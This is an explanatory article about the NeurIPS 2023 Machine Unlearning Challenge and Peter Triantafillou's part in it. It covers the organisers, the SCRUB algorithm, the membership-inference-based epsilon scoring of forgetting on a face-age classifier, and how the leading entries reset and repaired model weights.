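# Peter Triantafillou and the NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Challenge

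## What was the competition, and what part did Peter Triantafillou play in it?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if its training data had never included certain examples. The first competition on the subject ran in the autumn of 2023 as part of NeurIPS, one of the main annual conferences in machine learning. Researchers from Google, the University of Warwick and several other institutions organised it. Peter Triantafillou, a professor of data systems at Warwick, was one of the organisers.

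The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and a similar Canadian law may entitle people to have a company delete their photographs. Removing the files from a database is easy, but the company may already have trained a model on them. Each photograph used in training affects the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and deleting the files does not change those weights. Pedregosa and Eleni Triantafillou (2023) noted in *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge* that an outsider can sometimes work out from a model whether a given example was in its training data. This is called a membership inference attack, and it can expose a person whose record no longer exists anywhere else.

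The forget set is the training examples whose influence has to be removed, and the retain set is the rest of the training data, which the model may keep using. The original model is trained on both sets, and running an unlearning algorithm on it produces the unlearned model. The retrained model is what the company would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Eleni Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' paper on the competition's findings, uses A for the training procedure, D for the full dataset, S for the forget set and U for the unlearning algorithm. The original model is then A(D), the retrained model is A(D∖S), and the task is to make the unlearned model, U(A(D), S, D), as close as possible to A(D∖S).

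### Retraining as the standard

A retrained model is the natural standard for unlearning because it was not trained on the forget set, so nothing in its weights can come from that data. But training a large network is expensive, and deletion requests keep arriving. In Axios' *Machine forgetting* (2024), Seth Neel, a computer scientist at Harvard Business School, called retraining basically a "non-starter" because of its cost. An unlearning algorithm instead adjusts the original model, which is worth doing only if it costs much less than retraining.

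There is no single retrained model to compare an unlearned model with, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. The comparison therefore has to be between the distribution of models that retraining would produce and the distribution that the unlearning algorithm produces. Exact unlearning makes the two identical. For deep neural networks, the only known way to achieve this is to retrain all or part of the model. One design splits the data into portions, trains a small model on each and combines their outputs, so a deletion requires retraining only the small model that used the deleted data. This saves no work if the forget set is scattered across all the portions, and the combined model may be less accurate than an ordinary one.

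The competition was about approximate unlearning, which requires only that the distributions nearly match, usually without proof of how closely. In a report on a July 2025 roundtable, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that people often still sort unlearning into exact and approximate (FPF, 2025).

Some researchers question whether a retrained model is the right standard for judging unlearning. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), by Kurmanji, Peter Triantafillou and colleagues, reviewed two objections. Thudi and colleagues had shown in theory that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce almost the same weights, so matching a retrained model's weights does not prove that a model has forgotten anything. Goel and colleagues had objected that retraining with different settings produces different models, so an algorithm may be penalized for missing one particular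 target. The competition's design partly addressed both objections. It compared many runs of each algorithm with many retrained models, so a single chance match in weights had little effect, and it fixed the training procedure, so every entrant had the same target. Neither step shows that the target is the right one. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025), which Kurmanji co-wrote, still gives closeness to a retrained model as the widely accepted definition of unlearning, and adds that measuring it directly is impractical in large applications.

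### The organisers and the calendar

By 2023 researchers had many unlearning algorithms but no agreed way to compare them. Some papers reported a model's accuracy on the forget set, others its distance from a retrained model, and others the error rate of a membership inference attack. Pedregosa and Eleni Triantafillou called this inconsistency a serious impediment to progress. The organisers wanted to establish a common measure and open the problem to anyone. In their test case, a model estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces, and some of those people then ask for their pictures to be deleted.

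Eleni Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues (2023) wrote on the conference's page for the event, *NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Competition*, that the competition was the first of its kind to their knowledge. The page lists 14 organisers. Seven worked at Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, some while also holding a university chair: Eleni Triantafillou, Fabian Pedregosa, Peter Kairouz, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Vincent Dumoulin, Ioannis Mitliagkas and Isabelle Guyon. Three came from Warwick: Peter Triantafillou, Meghdad Kurmanji and Kairan Zhao. The other four were Sergio Escalera and Julio Jacques Junior of the University of Barcelona, Lisheng Sun Hosoya of Université Paris-Saclay and Jun Wan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Guyon was also president of ChaLearn, a non-profit that organises machine-learning contests, and Escalera was its vice-president, so the team had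 considerable experience of running them.

The competition opened about two months later than first planned. In their announcement of June 29, 2023, the organisers planned to take entries from mid-July to mid-September on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. They had released a starting kit the day before, with a simple unlearning algorithm and a toy metric for practice. A leftover line on the website of the NeurIPS Unlearning Competition gives a later plan, mid-August to mid-November. Submissions opened on September 11. *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023), which sets out the scoring rules, is dated August, a month after the original start, so the organisers may still have been settling the evaluation when the first entries were due. The website gives November 27 as the closing date for submissions, while Eleni Triantafillou and colleagues give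 November 30 as the last day of the contest. A three-hour session at the conference followed in December.

### From databases to SCRUB

Peter Triantafillou came to unlearning late in his career and from an unusual background. Most of his publications are about storing, searching and analysing large amounts of data. His CV (Triantafillou, 2024) lists a 1991 doctorate from the University of Waterloo on replicating data across distributed computer systems, followed by posts at Simon Fraser University, the Technical University of Crete, the University of Patras and the University of Glasgow. He moved to Warwick in 2017.

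Peter Triantafillou came to unlearning through his work on learned databases, in which a neural network trained on a table takes over part of the system's work. Because the network has captured the statistical pattern of the data, it can estimate how many rows a query will return, which helps the system plan the query, or give a quick approximate answer to a question about totals and averages. But rows are added and deleted all the time, so the network goes out of date. Triantafillou first worked on insertions with Kurmanji, then his doctoral student, in a paper published in June 2023 on updating such networks when the new rows look different from the old. Deletions were the other half of the problem, and according to his biography on the NeurIPS Unlearning Competition website, this thread "inevitably led him to work on machine unlearning".

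Kurmanji, Eleni Triantafillou and Peter Triantafillou (2023) brought the two subjects together in *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases*. They pointed out that deletions in a database are routine, sometimes more frequent than queries, whereas the machine-learning literature treats them as occasional. They also measured success differently. A network that estimates row counts should give the right answer about deleted rows as well as remaining ones, so they judged forgetting partly by how accurate the answers were after the deletion.

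The Warwick group already had its own unlearning algorithm, SCRUB, when the competition was announced. Kurmanji, Peter Triantafillou, Jamie Hayes and Eleni Triantafillou had released *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* about four months earlier, in February 2023, and they presented it at the same NeurIPS conference that hosted the competition. SCRUB works with two copies of the original model, a frozen teacher and a student that starts out identical to it and becomes the unlearned model.

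SCRUB compares the two copies' outputs on each training example. For an image, the output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible label, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another) gives the gap between the teacher's list and the student's. Call this gap d. SCRUB then adjusts the student's weights to make the following quantity as small as possible:

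α × (average d on the retain set) + γ × (average classification error on the retain set) − (average d on the forget set)

Here "classification error" is the usual cross-entropy training loss, and α and γ are weights that the user sets. The subtracted term causes forgetting because the total falls as the student's outputs on the forget set move away from the teacher's. Kurmanji and colleagues first tried that term alone and found that it also reduced accuracy on the data they wanted to keep. The first term prevents this by pulling the student towards the teacher on the retain set, and the second rewards correct answers there.

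Pulling and pushing at once made the training unstable, so SCRUB alternates one pass through the forget set, which pushes the student away, with one pass through the retain set, which pulls it back. It finishes with a few extra passes through the retain set to repair any remaining damage. Training stops once the student makes more errors on the forget set without doing worse on the rest.

For privacy, the error on the forget set can end up too high. If the model does suspiciously badly on a person's photograph, the errors reveal that somebody asked for its removal. So Kurmanji and colleagues added a rewinding step. They save a copy of the student after every pass, and at the end they measure its error on held-out examples of the same kind as the forget set, which the model never trained on. This estimates how badly a model would do on the forget set if it had never seen it. They then go back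 to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that estimate, so they don't need to retrain a model just to find the right level.

This leads to the paper's wider argument that forgetting means different things in different uses. Someone removing a bias wants the model never to repeat the biased labels, so the highest possible error on the forget set is best. Unlearning wrong labels succeeds if the model stops confusing the classes that those labels mixed up. When someone asks for deletion for privacy, the error needs to be only as high as that of a model retrained without their data.

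Their experiments, on small image datasets with three runs per setting, support this. In one, they swapped the labels of 100 training images between two classes. The original model then confused the two classes 92 times on average on the test images, compared with 18 for a retrained model and 20 after SCRUB. The Finetune baseline, which trains the original model a little longer on the retain set, still left 79 confusions. SCRUB did less well on privacy. In one test, the model had to forget 100 images of a single class, and an attacker tried to tell them from unseen images, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker was right 65% of the time against the original model, 54% against a retrained one and 78% after plain SCRUB, which was therefore worse than no unlearning. Rewinding brought the figure down to 59%, but it changed nothing in the other three settings in that comparison.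 An algorithm can thus pass the test for wrong labels and fail the one for privacy, so any single ranking of unlearning methods will depend heavily on the test chosen. Kurmanji and colleagues also acknowledged that SCRUB has no theoretical guarantee, so only tests like these can show whether it has worked.

The competition focused on privacy. Its scoring rule rewarded unlearned models whose outputs on the forget set were hard to distinguish from those of retrained models. This is close to the standard the SCRUB paper had proposed for cases where people ask for their data to be deleted, and fairly different from the one it had proposed for removing bias.

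### Peter Triantafillou's part

The Warwick group was Peter Triantafillou and two of his doctoral students, Kurmanji and Zhao. Kurmanji finished his doctorate in 2024 and moved to a research post at the University of Cambridge. Zhao was working on unlearning and on the privacy attacks used to test it. At the conference session, Peter Triantafillou and Eleni Triantafillou gave the introductory talk, *A crash intro on unlearning* (2023), which was scheduled for ten minutes. Kairouz then explained the evaluation metric, and Pedregosa and several entrants presented the best submissions. Peter Triantafillou wrote the findings paper of June 2024 with the 13 other organisers and Hayes, his co-author on SCRUB.

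He also discussed the competition publicly, telling Axios in January 2024 that unlearning is a "tug of war" between keeping a network accurate on the remaining data and forgetting the data people want removed. He has continued to work on the subject. The University of Warwick's *Peter Triantafillou* page lists AI safety, and machine unlearning in particular, first among his current interests. The latest publication it lists is a July 2026 paper with Zhao and Eleni Triantafillou on reducing memorisation in image generators.

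It is harder to say how much of the competition's design was Peter Triantafillou's, because the organisers did not publish who did what. The limited evidence suggests a larger role for the Google members. Pedregosa and Eleni Triantafillou wrote the announcement and marked themselves in it as equal contributors. The scoring document is credited to "the organizers" as a group, but it directs questions to Eleni Triantafillou and Kairouz as corresponding authors. Eleni Triantafillou is also the corresponding author of the findings paper. This doesn't rule out a large contribution from Peter Triantafillou, but there isn't enough evidence to credit him with the scoring method or with leading the competition.

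His earlier research is easier to trace in the competition. For the SCRUB paper, he and his co-authors had adapted LiRA, a strong membership inference attack, to test whether a model had forgotten an example or had never seen it. The competition's organisers announced an evaluation inspired by attacks such as LiRA, and Eleni Triantafillou and colleagues cite the SCRUB paper among the works that had adapted such attacks to unlearning. They also compared the leading entries with existing methods, including SCRUB. He shares the credit with Kurmanji and Eleni Triantafillou, who were also his co-authors on the SCRUB paper and fellow organisers, and any of the three could have brought the idea to the competition.

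## What did entrants have to do, and how was forgetting scored?

Entrants had to write a program that would make an age classifier forget a few hundred photographs of faces, without seeing the photographs or the classifier. The organisers ran each program 512 times and compared the models it produced with 512 retrained models. An entry scored well if the two groups were hard to tell apart and the classifier lost little accuracy.

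### The photographs and the classifier

The photographs came from CASIA-SURF, a dataset for teaching face-recognition systems to detect fake faces. Two of the organisers, Wan and Escalera, had helped to build it. Each image is labelled with one of ten age groups. The competition used about 30,400 images, with 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. In June, Pedregosa and Eleni Triantafillou had planned to score entries on several datasets of real faces, but the competition used only this one.

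The original model was a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers. The organisers trained it for 30 epochs (passes through the training data). It then put 98.98% of the training images and 96.43% of the test images in the right age group. One age group was far larger than the rest, so the organisers gave more weight to errors on the rare groups during training.

The forget set was about 2% of the training images, or a little under 500. The organisers divided the data by person, so each person's training images were either all in the forget set or all in the retain set. People who ask a company to delete their pictures presumably want all of them deleted. Dividing by person also makes the test cleaner, because a model retrained on other photographs of the same face could have learned much the same things from those.

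The forget set, though, covered only two of the ten age groups in the training data, and the great majority of its images came from the largest group, so the scores are weak evidence of how well an algorithm forgets people from the rarer groups. The aim was not to make the model fail on these images. Eleni Triantafillou and colleagues report that retrained models still classified 85.6% of the forget set correctly.

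### Writing code for hidden data

Entrants submitted code, whereas in an ordinary Kaggle contest they download a dataset, work on it at home and submit predictions. Eleni Triantafillou (2023) recommended in her September 11 message, *Competition launched!*, that they replace the contents of one function, called "unlearning", in the organisers' starter notebook. The function received the original model, the retain set and the forget set, and had to return a model with new weights. Entrants could test ideas on public data such as CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, but their only feedback on the real task was their leaderboard score.

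An entry was valid only if all 512 runs finished within eight hours, which left about 56 seconds for each. One entrant asked on the competition's forum whether the runs used different divisions of the data. Eleni Triantafillou replied that they all used the same retain and forget sets, and that the runs were repeated to estimate the distribution of unlearned models.

All 512 runs also started from the same original model. A stricter test would train many original models and run the algorithm once on each, but the organisers considered this impractical for a public contest. Using a single original model puts algorithms with little randomness of their own at a disadvantage, because they will produce nearly the same model every time, while the retrained models will vary more. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*,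 found that repeated runs from a single trained model can give unrepresentative results.

During the contest, the public leaderboard showed scores for one division of the training data into retain and forget sets. The organisers then made a second division with a new random seed and used it for the private leaderboard, which decided the prizes, as is common on Kaggle. Someone who submits dozens of versions and keeps the best may only have found settings that happen to suit one forget set. The second division guarded against that, but not against settings that suit only CASIA-SURF or ResNet-18, because the dataset and model stayed the same.

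The organisers published most of the scoring method on the day the contest opened, including the formula for ε and the points table. They withheld the exact attacks and the function that reduced a model's output to a single number, because they wanted algorithms that forget well in general, not ones built around the details of the test. *Machine Unlearning*, a set of slides about the competition by Eleni Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues, listed two "nightmare scenarios": that nobody would beat the Finetune baseline, and that somebody would find a "backdoor" in the evaluation and win without really unlearning anything.

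The organisers released the scoring code in May 2024, but without the photographs. In *Evaluation code for the NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning competition*, Eleni Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues tell users to request the dataset from Wan with a signed licence. In *When unlearning is free*, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) described the dataset as inaccessible because of licensing restrictions and ran the code on CIFAR-10 and a similar dataset instead.

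### The definition behind the score

The organisers' definition of unlearning has two parameters, ε and δ. Let R be any set of possible models. An unlearning algorithm U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning, for a given dataset D, forget set S and training procedure A, if both of these hold for every R:

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

Neither retraining nor unlearning may be much more likely than the other to produce any given kind of model. The factor e^ε limits the ratio of the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance. If both parameters are zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. With δ at zero, an ε of 0.5 allows one probability to be about 1.6 times the other, and an ε of 6 allows a factor of about 400. The organisers fixed δ at a small value and compared entries by ε.

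This way of measuring comes from differential privacy, which is a guarantee about training. A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing any single example, in any dataset, changes the distribution of trained models only slightly, with "slightly" defined by ε and δ in the same way. A group version covers adding or removing up to k examples at once. If a training procedure has this guarantee for groups as large as the forget set, the original model is already close enough to a retrained one that no unlearning algorithm is needed.

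Such a guarantee usually reduces accuracy, since the training procedure has to limit the influence of every example in case someone later asks for its removal. Unlearning only has to deal with the examples people ask to remove. The organisers hoped this would allow a better trade-off, and in their slides they cite a proof by Sekhari and colleagues that it can for a class of problems simpler than deep learning.

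The competition's definition is also weaker than others in the unlearning literature, because it applies to one fixed dataset and one fixed forget set. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) use a stricter definition, certified unlearning, which requires the guarantee to hold for every possible forget set. A low ε in the competition doesn't guarantee a similarly low ε when a different group of people asks for deletion.

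Researchers normally establish a value of ε by mathematical proof. The organisers considered asking entrants for proofs, but someone would have had to check each one. Most existing proofs also applied only to convex problems, where training cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum, and training a deep network is not a convex problem. The organisers therefore estimated ε by experiment.

### From outputs to ε

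The slides explain the experiment as a guessing game. An auditor receives a model and must decide whether it is a retrained model or an unlearned one. If even a skilled auditor does no better than chance over many rounds, the unlearning has worked.

A ResNet-18 has millions of weights, and comparing distributions over that many numbers is very hard. The organisers instead compared the models' outputs on each photograph in the forget set. They put the photograph through all 512 unlearned and all 512 retrained models and noted the probability p that each model gave to the correct age group. They then converted p to log(p/(1−p)), using natural logarithms, as in the LiRA attack. This spreads out values that would otherwise bunch up near 1. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 become 4.6 and 6.9. Each photograph therefore had two groups of 512 numbers. The organisers kept the photographs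 separate because some are much harder to classify than others, and pooling them would have blurred the comparison.

An attack here is a simple rule for sorting the numbers back into their groups. The simplest has one threshold. If the retrained models have the higher median, for example, the rule labels every number above the threshold "retrained" and every number below it "unlearned". This fails when the groups have the same centre but one is more spread out. Eleni Triantafillou and colleagues found such cases, so they also used rules with two thresholds, which assign everything between them to the more sharply peaked group. They worried that rules with three or more would fit chance patterns in the 512 numbers.

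Every attack makes two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unlearned models that it labels "retrained", and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of retrained models that it labels "unlearned". These rates lead directly to ε. Let R be the set of models that the attack labels "retrained". A retrained model falls in R with probability 1−FNR and an unlearned model with probability FPR, so the first inequality in the definition becomes

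1 − FNR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

which means that ε must be at least log((1−δ−FNR)/FPR). The second inequality, applied to the models outside R, gives the same expression with the two rates exchanged. The organisers took the larger of the two:

ε = max{log((1−δ−FPR)/FNR), log((1−δ−FNR)/FPR)}

An attack can thus show only that ε is at least a certain size. A weak attack will find a low value even for a poor unlearning algorithm, so the organisers tried many thresholds on each photograph and kept the highest ε. To save computing time, they used the measured error rates without allowing for sampling error.

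The formula breaks down when an error rate is zero. If both are zero, the attack has separated the groups perfectly, and the organisers set ε to infinity. If only one is zero, they discarded the attack. This rule can help entrants by discarding a strong attack, such as one with no false positives and very few false negatives, but the scoring would hardly work without it. A threshold placed at the very edge of the data may pick out a single retrained model and no unlearned ones. Its FPR is then zero and the formula gives an infinite ε, even though the attack has missed the other 511 retrained models. The organisers assumed that a lone zero came from having too few models, and that a larger sample would produce a few errors.

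The number of models also limits how high a finite ε can go, regardless of the algorithm being tested. With 512 in each group, the lowest error rate above zero is one mistake in 512. If both rates are that low and δ is negligible, ε is log(511), or about 6.2. Above that, the method can only report perfect separation. Kleiman and colleagues used 20 models of each kind in one experiment, which lowers the limit to log(19), or about 2.9, so scores from that experiment aren't comparable with the competition's. Sarmasarkar and colleagues designed an attack that makes many guesses about each unlearned model at once, and it often put ε above 50 for methods without a proven guarantee.

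Small samples can also raise ε by chance. Suppose an attack labels only six models "retrained", and five of them really are. The FPR is 1/512, the FNR is 507/512, and ε is log(5), about 1.6. If the two distributions were identical, six models would still divide at least that unevenly about one time in five. The strongest attack is selected from many possible thresholds, so its score will often reflect a chance split like this. Even a second batch of retrained models would be unlikely to get the maximum score. The organisers acknowledged that 512 models were fewer than they wanted, but more would have made each submission too slow to score.

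### From ε to the final score

Each photograph in the forget set earned points according to its ε. The points table in the NeurIPS Unlearning Competition's scoring document gives 1 point for an ε below 0.5, half a point from 0.5 up to 1, and so on, halving at every step of 0.5. There are 13 steps, ending at 6.5, just above the highest finite value that 512 models can produce. The 2024 findings paper gives a slightly different formula that, taken literally, would award 2 points in the first step, but it also numbers the steps from 1, which agrees with the original table.

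In a hypothetical example with δ set to zero, the strongest attack on one photograph has an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.3. The two candidates for ε are log(0.8/0.3), about 0.98, and log(0.7/0.2), about 1.25. The larger one counts, so the photograph earns 0.25 points. The forget set also contains three more photographs, with the values below.

| Photograph | ε | Points |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 1 |
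| Second | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Third (worked out above) | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | 2.2 | 0.0625 |

The forgetting quality F is the average of the points, here 1.8125/4, or about 0.453. The last step adjusts F for accuracy:

final score = F × (retain accuracy of unlearned models / retain accuracy of retrained models) × (test accuracy of unlearned models / test accuracy of retrained models)

If the unlearned models average 0.95 on the retain set against 0.98 for the retrained ones, and 0.94 on the test set against 0.96, the final score is 0.453 × 0.969 × 0.979, or about 0.430.

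The organisers considered using the highest ε in the forget set instead of an average. That would have been closer in spirit to differential privacy, which protects everyone, including the person whose data is hardest to hide. But they thought it would be too pessimistic, and they found that many algorithms had a similar highest ε but differed a good deal on other photographs. In the example above, the highest ε is 2.2. An algorithm that left all four photographs at 2.2 would have the same highest ε, but its F would be only 0.0625. The organisers preferred points to a plain average of the ε values because the estimates are noisy, and small errors usually don't change the points.

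Averaging the scores disadvantages the people whose photographs are hardest to forget. An algorithm gains about 0.015 points for lowering one photograph's ε from 6.1 to 3.1, but half a point for lowering another's from 0.7 to 0.3. Entrants who wanted to win therefore had little reason to work on the photographs of the people most exposed to a membership inference attack.

The scoring also favoured forgetting over accuracy. An entry that lowered every photograph by one step would double its F, and could then lose up to 29% of its relative accuracy on both the retain set and the test set before the gain disappeared. A company would have little use for an age classifier that had lost that much accuracy. The organisers said that a single number cannot capture all these trade-offs, but Kaggle needed one to rank the entries.

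The organisers rejected any algorithm that took longer than about 20% of the retraining time, though their slides put the limit at 10%. Approximate unlearning is less reliable than retraining, so they wanted it to save a lot of time. Speed within the limit did not affect the score, so entrants had good reason to use all the time allowed. If 56 seconds was indeed 20% of the retraining time, retraining this classifier took less than five minutes, and a company with a model that small could simply retrain it.

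## Who took part, and how did the leading entries work?

The competition drew entries from 1,338 people in 72 countries. It was the first competition for 500 of them, and 44 of those newcomers made the top 100. The organisers' slides list 5,161 registrations. Eleni Triantafillou and colleagues counted 1,121 teams and 1,923 submissions at the close. Elsewhere, their findings paper gives the number of teams as nearly 1,200, which is closer to the 1,188 in *NeurIPS 2023 Competition*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues' write-up of the eighth-place entry.

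### The ranking and the prizes

Kaggle normally awards points and medals that count towards a user's standing on the site. This contest offered neither, and one person replied to Eleni Triantafillou's launch message that this would "dramatically reduce participation". The contest did offer seven cash prizes worth $50,000 in all, according to *Kaggleで賞金200万円ゲットした話* (a talk about winning two million yen on Kaggle) by toshi_k (2024), a member of the fifth-place team identified here by Kaggle username.

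| Place | Team | Prize | Use of the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fanchuan | $10,000 | Trains on it |
| 2 | Kookmin University (LD&BGW&KJH) | $9,000 | Uses it to choose which weights to reset |
| 3 | Seif Eddine Achour | $8,000 | None |
| 4 | Sebastian Oleszko | $7,000 | None |
| 5 | toshi_k & marvelworld | $6,000 | Trains about half of its models on it |
| 6 | Algorithmic Amnesiacs | $5,000 | None |
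| 7 | Jiaxi Sun | $5,000 | None |
| 8 | Forget | None | None |

The organisers could not reproduce the fifth-place entry, so they left it out of their later analysis. They call the other seven Fanchuan, Kookmin, Seif, Sebastian, Amnesiacs, Sun and Forget.

toshi_k's team scored 0.0785 on the private leaderboard. Under the points table, an entry would earn about that much if every photograph had an ε near 2, part of which would be due to chance. About 40% of the leaderboard beat the Finetune baseline, which toshi_k thought too strong for a starting example. One epoch of training on the retain set did well, and a second lowered the score.

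### Erasing and repairing

The Finetune baseline relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier as it trains on something else. But this baseline trained the model on more photographs of faces with the same age labels, which probably did little to change what the model had learned about the forget set. After fine-tuning, the model still classified 93.6% of the forget set correctly, compared with 85.6% for retrained models.

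The leading teams damaged the model and then trained it further. Eleni Triantafillou and colleagues call these steps the erase phase and the repair phase. They add that the division is approximate, because training on the retain set also erases a little.

Some teams erased by training the model against the forget set, but most gave some of the model's weights new random values or added random noise to them. Five of the eight entries did not use the photographs in the forget set at all. This can work because retraining doesn't use them either, and a partial reset followed by a few epochs on the retain set is a shortened version of retraining. The reset removes whatever those weights held about the forget set, while the remaining weights save the model from having to learn everything again. Resetting more of the model makes it forget more, but also leaves it more to relearn in the roughly 56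 seconds allowed for each run.

Random resets also suited the scoring, because all 512 runs started from the same original model, which put algorithms with little randomness of their own at a disadvantage.

### Fanchuan

The winning entry starts with a single pass through the forget set that makes the model unsure about those photographs. It reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output and a uniform one, which gives each of the ten age groups a probability of 10%. For one photograph with probabilities p₁ to p₁₀, that divergence is

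log 10 − H, where H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₀ log p₁₀)

H is the entropy of the output, a measure of the model's uncertainty. If the model gives 99% to one age group and spreads the rest evenly, H is about 0.08 and the divergence is about 2.2. If the output is uniform, H is log 10, about 2.3, and the divergence is zero.

Eight rounds follow, each with a forgetting pass and a repair pass. In the forgetting pass, Fanchuan pairs batches from the forget set with random batches from the retain set and makes the model's outputs on the two less alike. It measures likeness by the dot product of the outputs, which is large when both favour the same age groups. This is a form of contrastive loss. The repair pass is one epoch of ordinary training on the retain set. According to the organisers' slides, the team increased the batch size from 64 to 258 to make room for eight rounds instead of six.

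If the method stopped at uniform outputs, even a weak attack could distinguish the model from retrained ones, which classify most of the forget set correctly. On the log(p/(1−p)) scale used in the scoring, a probability of 10% becomes −2.2 and one of 90% becomes +2.2. The repair passes therefore have to bring the outputs back up to the right level. Training on the retain set restores the model's general ability to predict age from faces, including those in the forget set. The hope is that it does not restore what the model had memorised about the particular photographs.

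SCRUB alternates between the two sets in much the same way, but Fanchuan lacks SCRUB's optional rewinding step, so its number of rounds and learning rates have to be set correctly in advance.

### Kookmin

The second-place team used gradients to choose 30% of the weights in the convolutional layers, which detect patterns in an image, and reset them to new random values. A weight's gradient shows how the model's error would change if that weight changed slightly. For each weight, the team computed one gradient on the forget set and another on an equally large random sample of the retain set, then took the difference between the two. It reset the weights whose differences were closest to zero.

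Suppose a weight has a gradient of 0.50 on the retain set and 0.48 on the forget set. The difference is only 0.02, so both sets push the weight in the same direction. Kookmin resets this weight because further training on the retain set would tend to keep whatever it stores about the forget set. If the gradients are 0.50 and −0.30, the difference is 0.80. Kookmin keeps this weight because ordinary training on the retain set should already move it away from values that fit the forget set.

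The repair phase trains the model for five epochs on the retain set. The learning rate rises from 0.00033 to 0.001 over the first three epochs and then falls back. Convolutional weights that were not reset use a tenth of this rate, so most of the relearning happens in the reset weights.

Doun Lee was one of the entrants who spoke in the conference session *Highlights of top submitted unlearning algorithms* (Pedregosa, Lee and colleagues, 2023), and has since developed the idea with others at Kookmin. *Weight initialization based on gradient similarity for versatile machine unlearning* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. Researchers in that field protect an old task by keeping its gradients in line with those of the new one. Lee and colleagues wanted the opposite result, so they remove the weights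 where the gradients agree. The reasoning seems sound for weights that both sets use heavily. But the difference between the gradients is also small when both are close to zero, so some of the 30% of weights removed may have mattered little to either set.

Lee and colleagues also object to methods that directly raise the error or the entropy on the forget set, because these may hide only the property they target and leave others exposed to an attacker. Fanchuan's entry begins with such a step. The competition could not have shown whether the objection is right, because its attacks used only the probability of the correct age group.

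### Seif

Achour's third-place entry adds zero-mean random noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 to convolutional weights. Weights in a network like this are usually well below 0.1 in size, so the noise is much larger than the weights it changes. Achour called this step "vision confusion" and argued in the organisers' slides that the model loses the details and keeps the general idea. Adding the noise takes almost no time, so nearly all the allowed time goes to repairing the model. The entry trains the model for three epochs on the retain set, adds noise again with a standard deviation of only 0.005, and then trains for a final epoch to stabilise the model.

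In the repair phase, Seif gives photographs from the most common age group a weight of 1 in the loss and all others a weight of 0.05. This reverses the weighting that the organisers used in training, so it takes Seif further from the procedure it is supposed to imitate. It may have helped because most of the forget set came from the most common group, and the forgetting quality depended mainly on how closely the models matched on that group.

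Achour objects in his slides that a retrained model is not always the ideal target, and that similarity to it is weak evidence of how well an algorithm unlearns.

### Sebastian

Oleszko's fourth-place entry comes closest to retraining. In the convolutional and fully connected layers, it replaces the 99% of weights with the smallest absolute values with new random values and sets the biases (constants added to each layer's output) to zero. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Oleszko found that a network could recover most of its accuracy after this reset. The remaining 1% of weights seem to hold enough general information about the task to speed up relearning, and they can hold little detail about individual photographs.

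A model rebuilt this quickly will tend to be less sure of its answers than one trained for 30 epochs. Sebastian corrects for that by adding a second term to the usual training loss. For each photograph in the retain set, the repair phase tries to reduce

classification error + (H of the new model − H of the original model)²

where H is again the entropy of the output. The second term makes the new model as certain or uncertain as the original was about the same photograph, without telling it which age group to choose. This should bring it closer to a retrained model, which also had 30 epochs to become confident about the retain set. The classification error gives extra weight to the rare age groups, as the original training did and Seif did not.

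Repair lasts 3.2 epochs, which Oleszko thought might not be the best choice. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024), a separate comparison of unlearning methods, says the entry also stores the finished weights at half the usual numerical precision.

### Fifth to eighth place

toshi_k and marvelworld combined two algorithms. toshi_k's transposes the small grids of numbers in the convolutional layers, swapping rows and columns, and then trains for three epochs on the retain set. This scrambles the patterns that the layers detect while leaving the values themselves in place. marvelworld's tries to reproduce the mistakes that a retrained model would make. It compares the original model with a fine-tuned one and one trained from scratch, looks for photographs in the forget set that they get wrong with high confidence, and gives those photographs the wrong labels. It then trains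 for one epoch on both sets.

The team's best private score came from 246 models made with toshi_k's method and 266 made with marvelworld's. Mixing the two methods makes the 512 models more varied, which the scoring could reward. That variety doesn't help a person who has asked for their data to be deleted, because a company would normally deploy only one model.

The Amnesiacs, who placed sixth, came from the Euclid Team and the Archimedes research unit in Greece. Their method resets the first and last layers, which differed most between models trained on all of CIFAR-10 and models trained on part of it. The reset model then trains for three epochs to copy the original's outputs on validation photographs. Neither model was previously trained on these photographs, so the copying should pass on general knowledge but little of what the original had memorised. The reset model then trains for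 three more epochs on the retain set, using both the correct labels and the original's outputs.

Sun resets only the last layer. At the start of each of several epochs, it adds noise to nine randomly chosen layers, then trains those layers on the retain set. It ends with a few epochs of ordinary training.

The Forget entry resets randomly chosen layers and then trains the model to match the original's outputs, in three or four cycles. The findings paper describes this matching as done on the retain set in one place and on the forget set in another. Ahn and colleagues state that they used only the retain set, with a little random noise added to the images.

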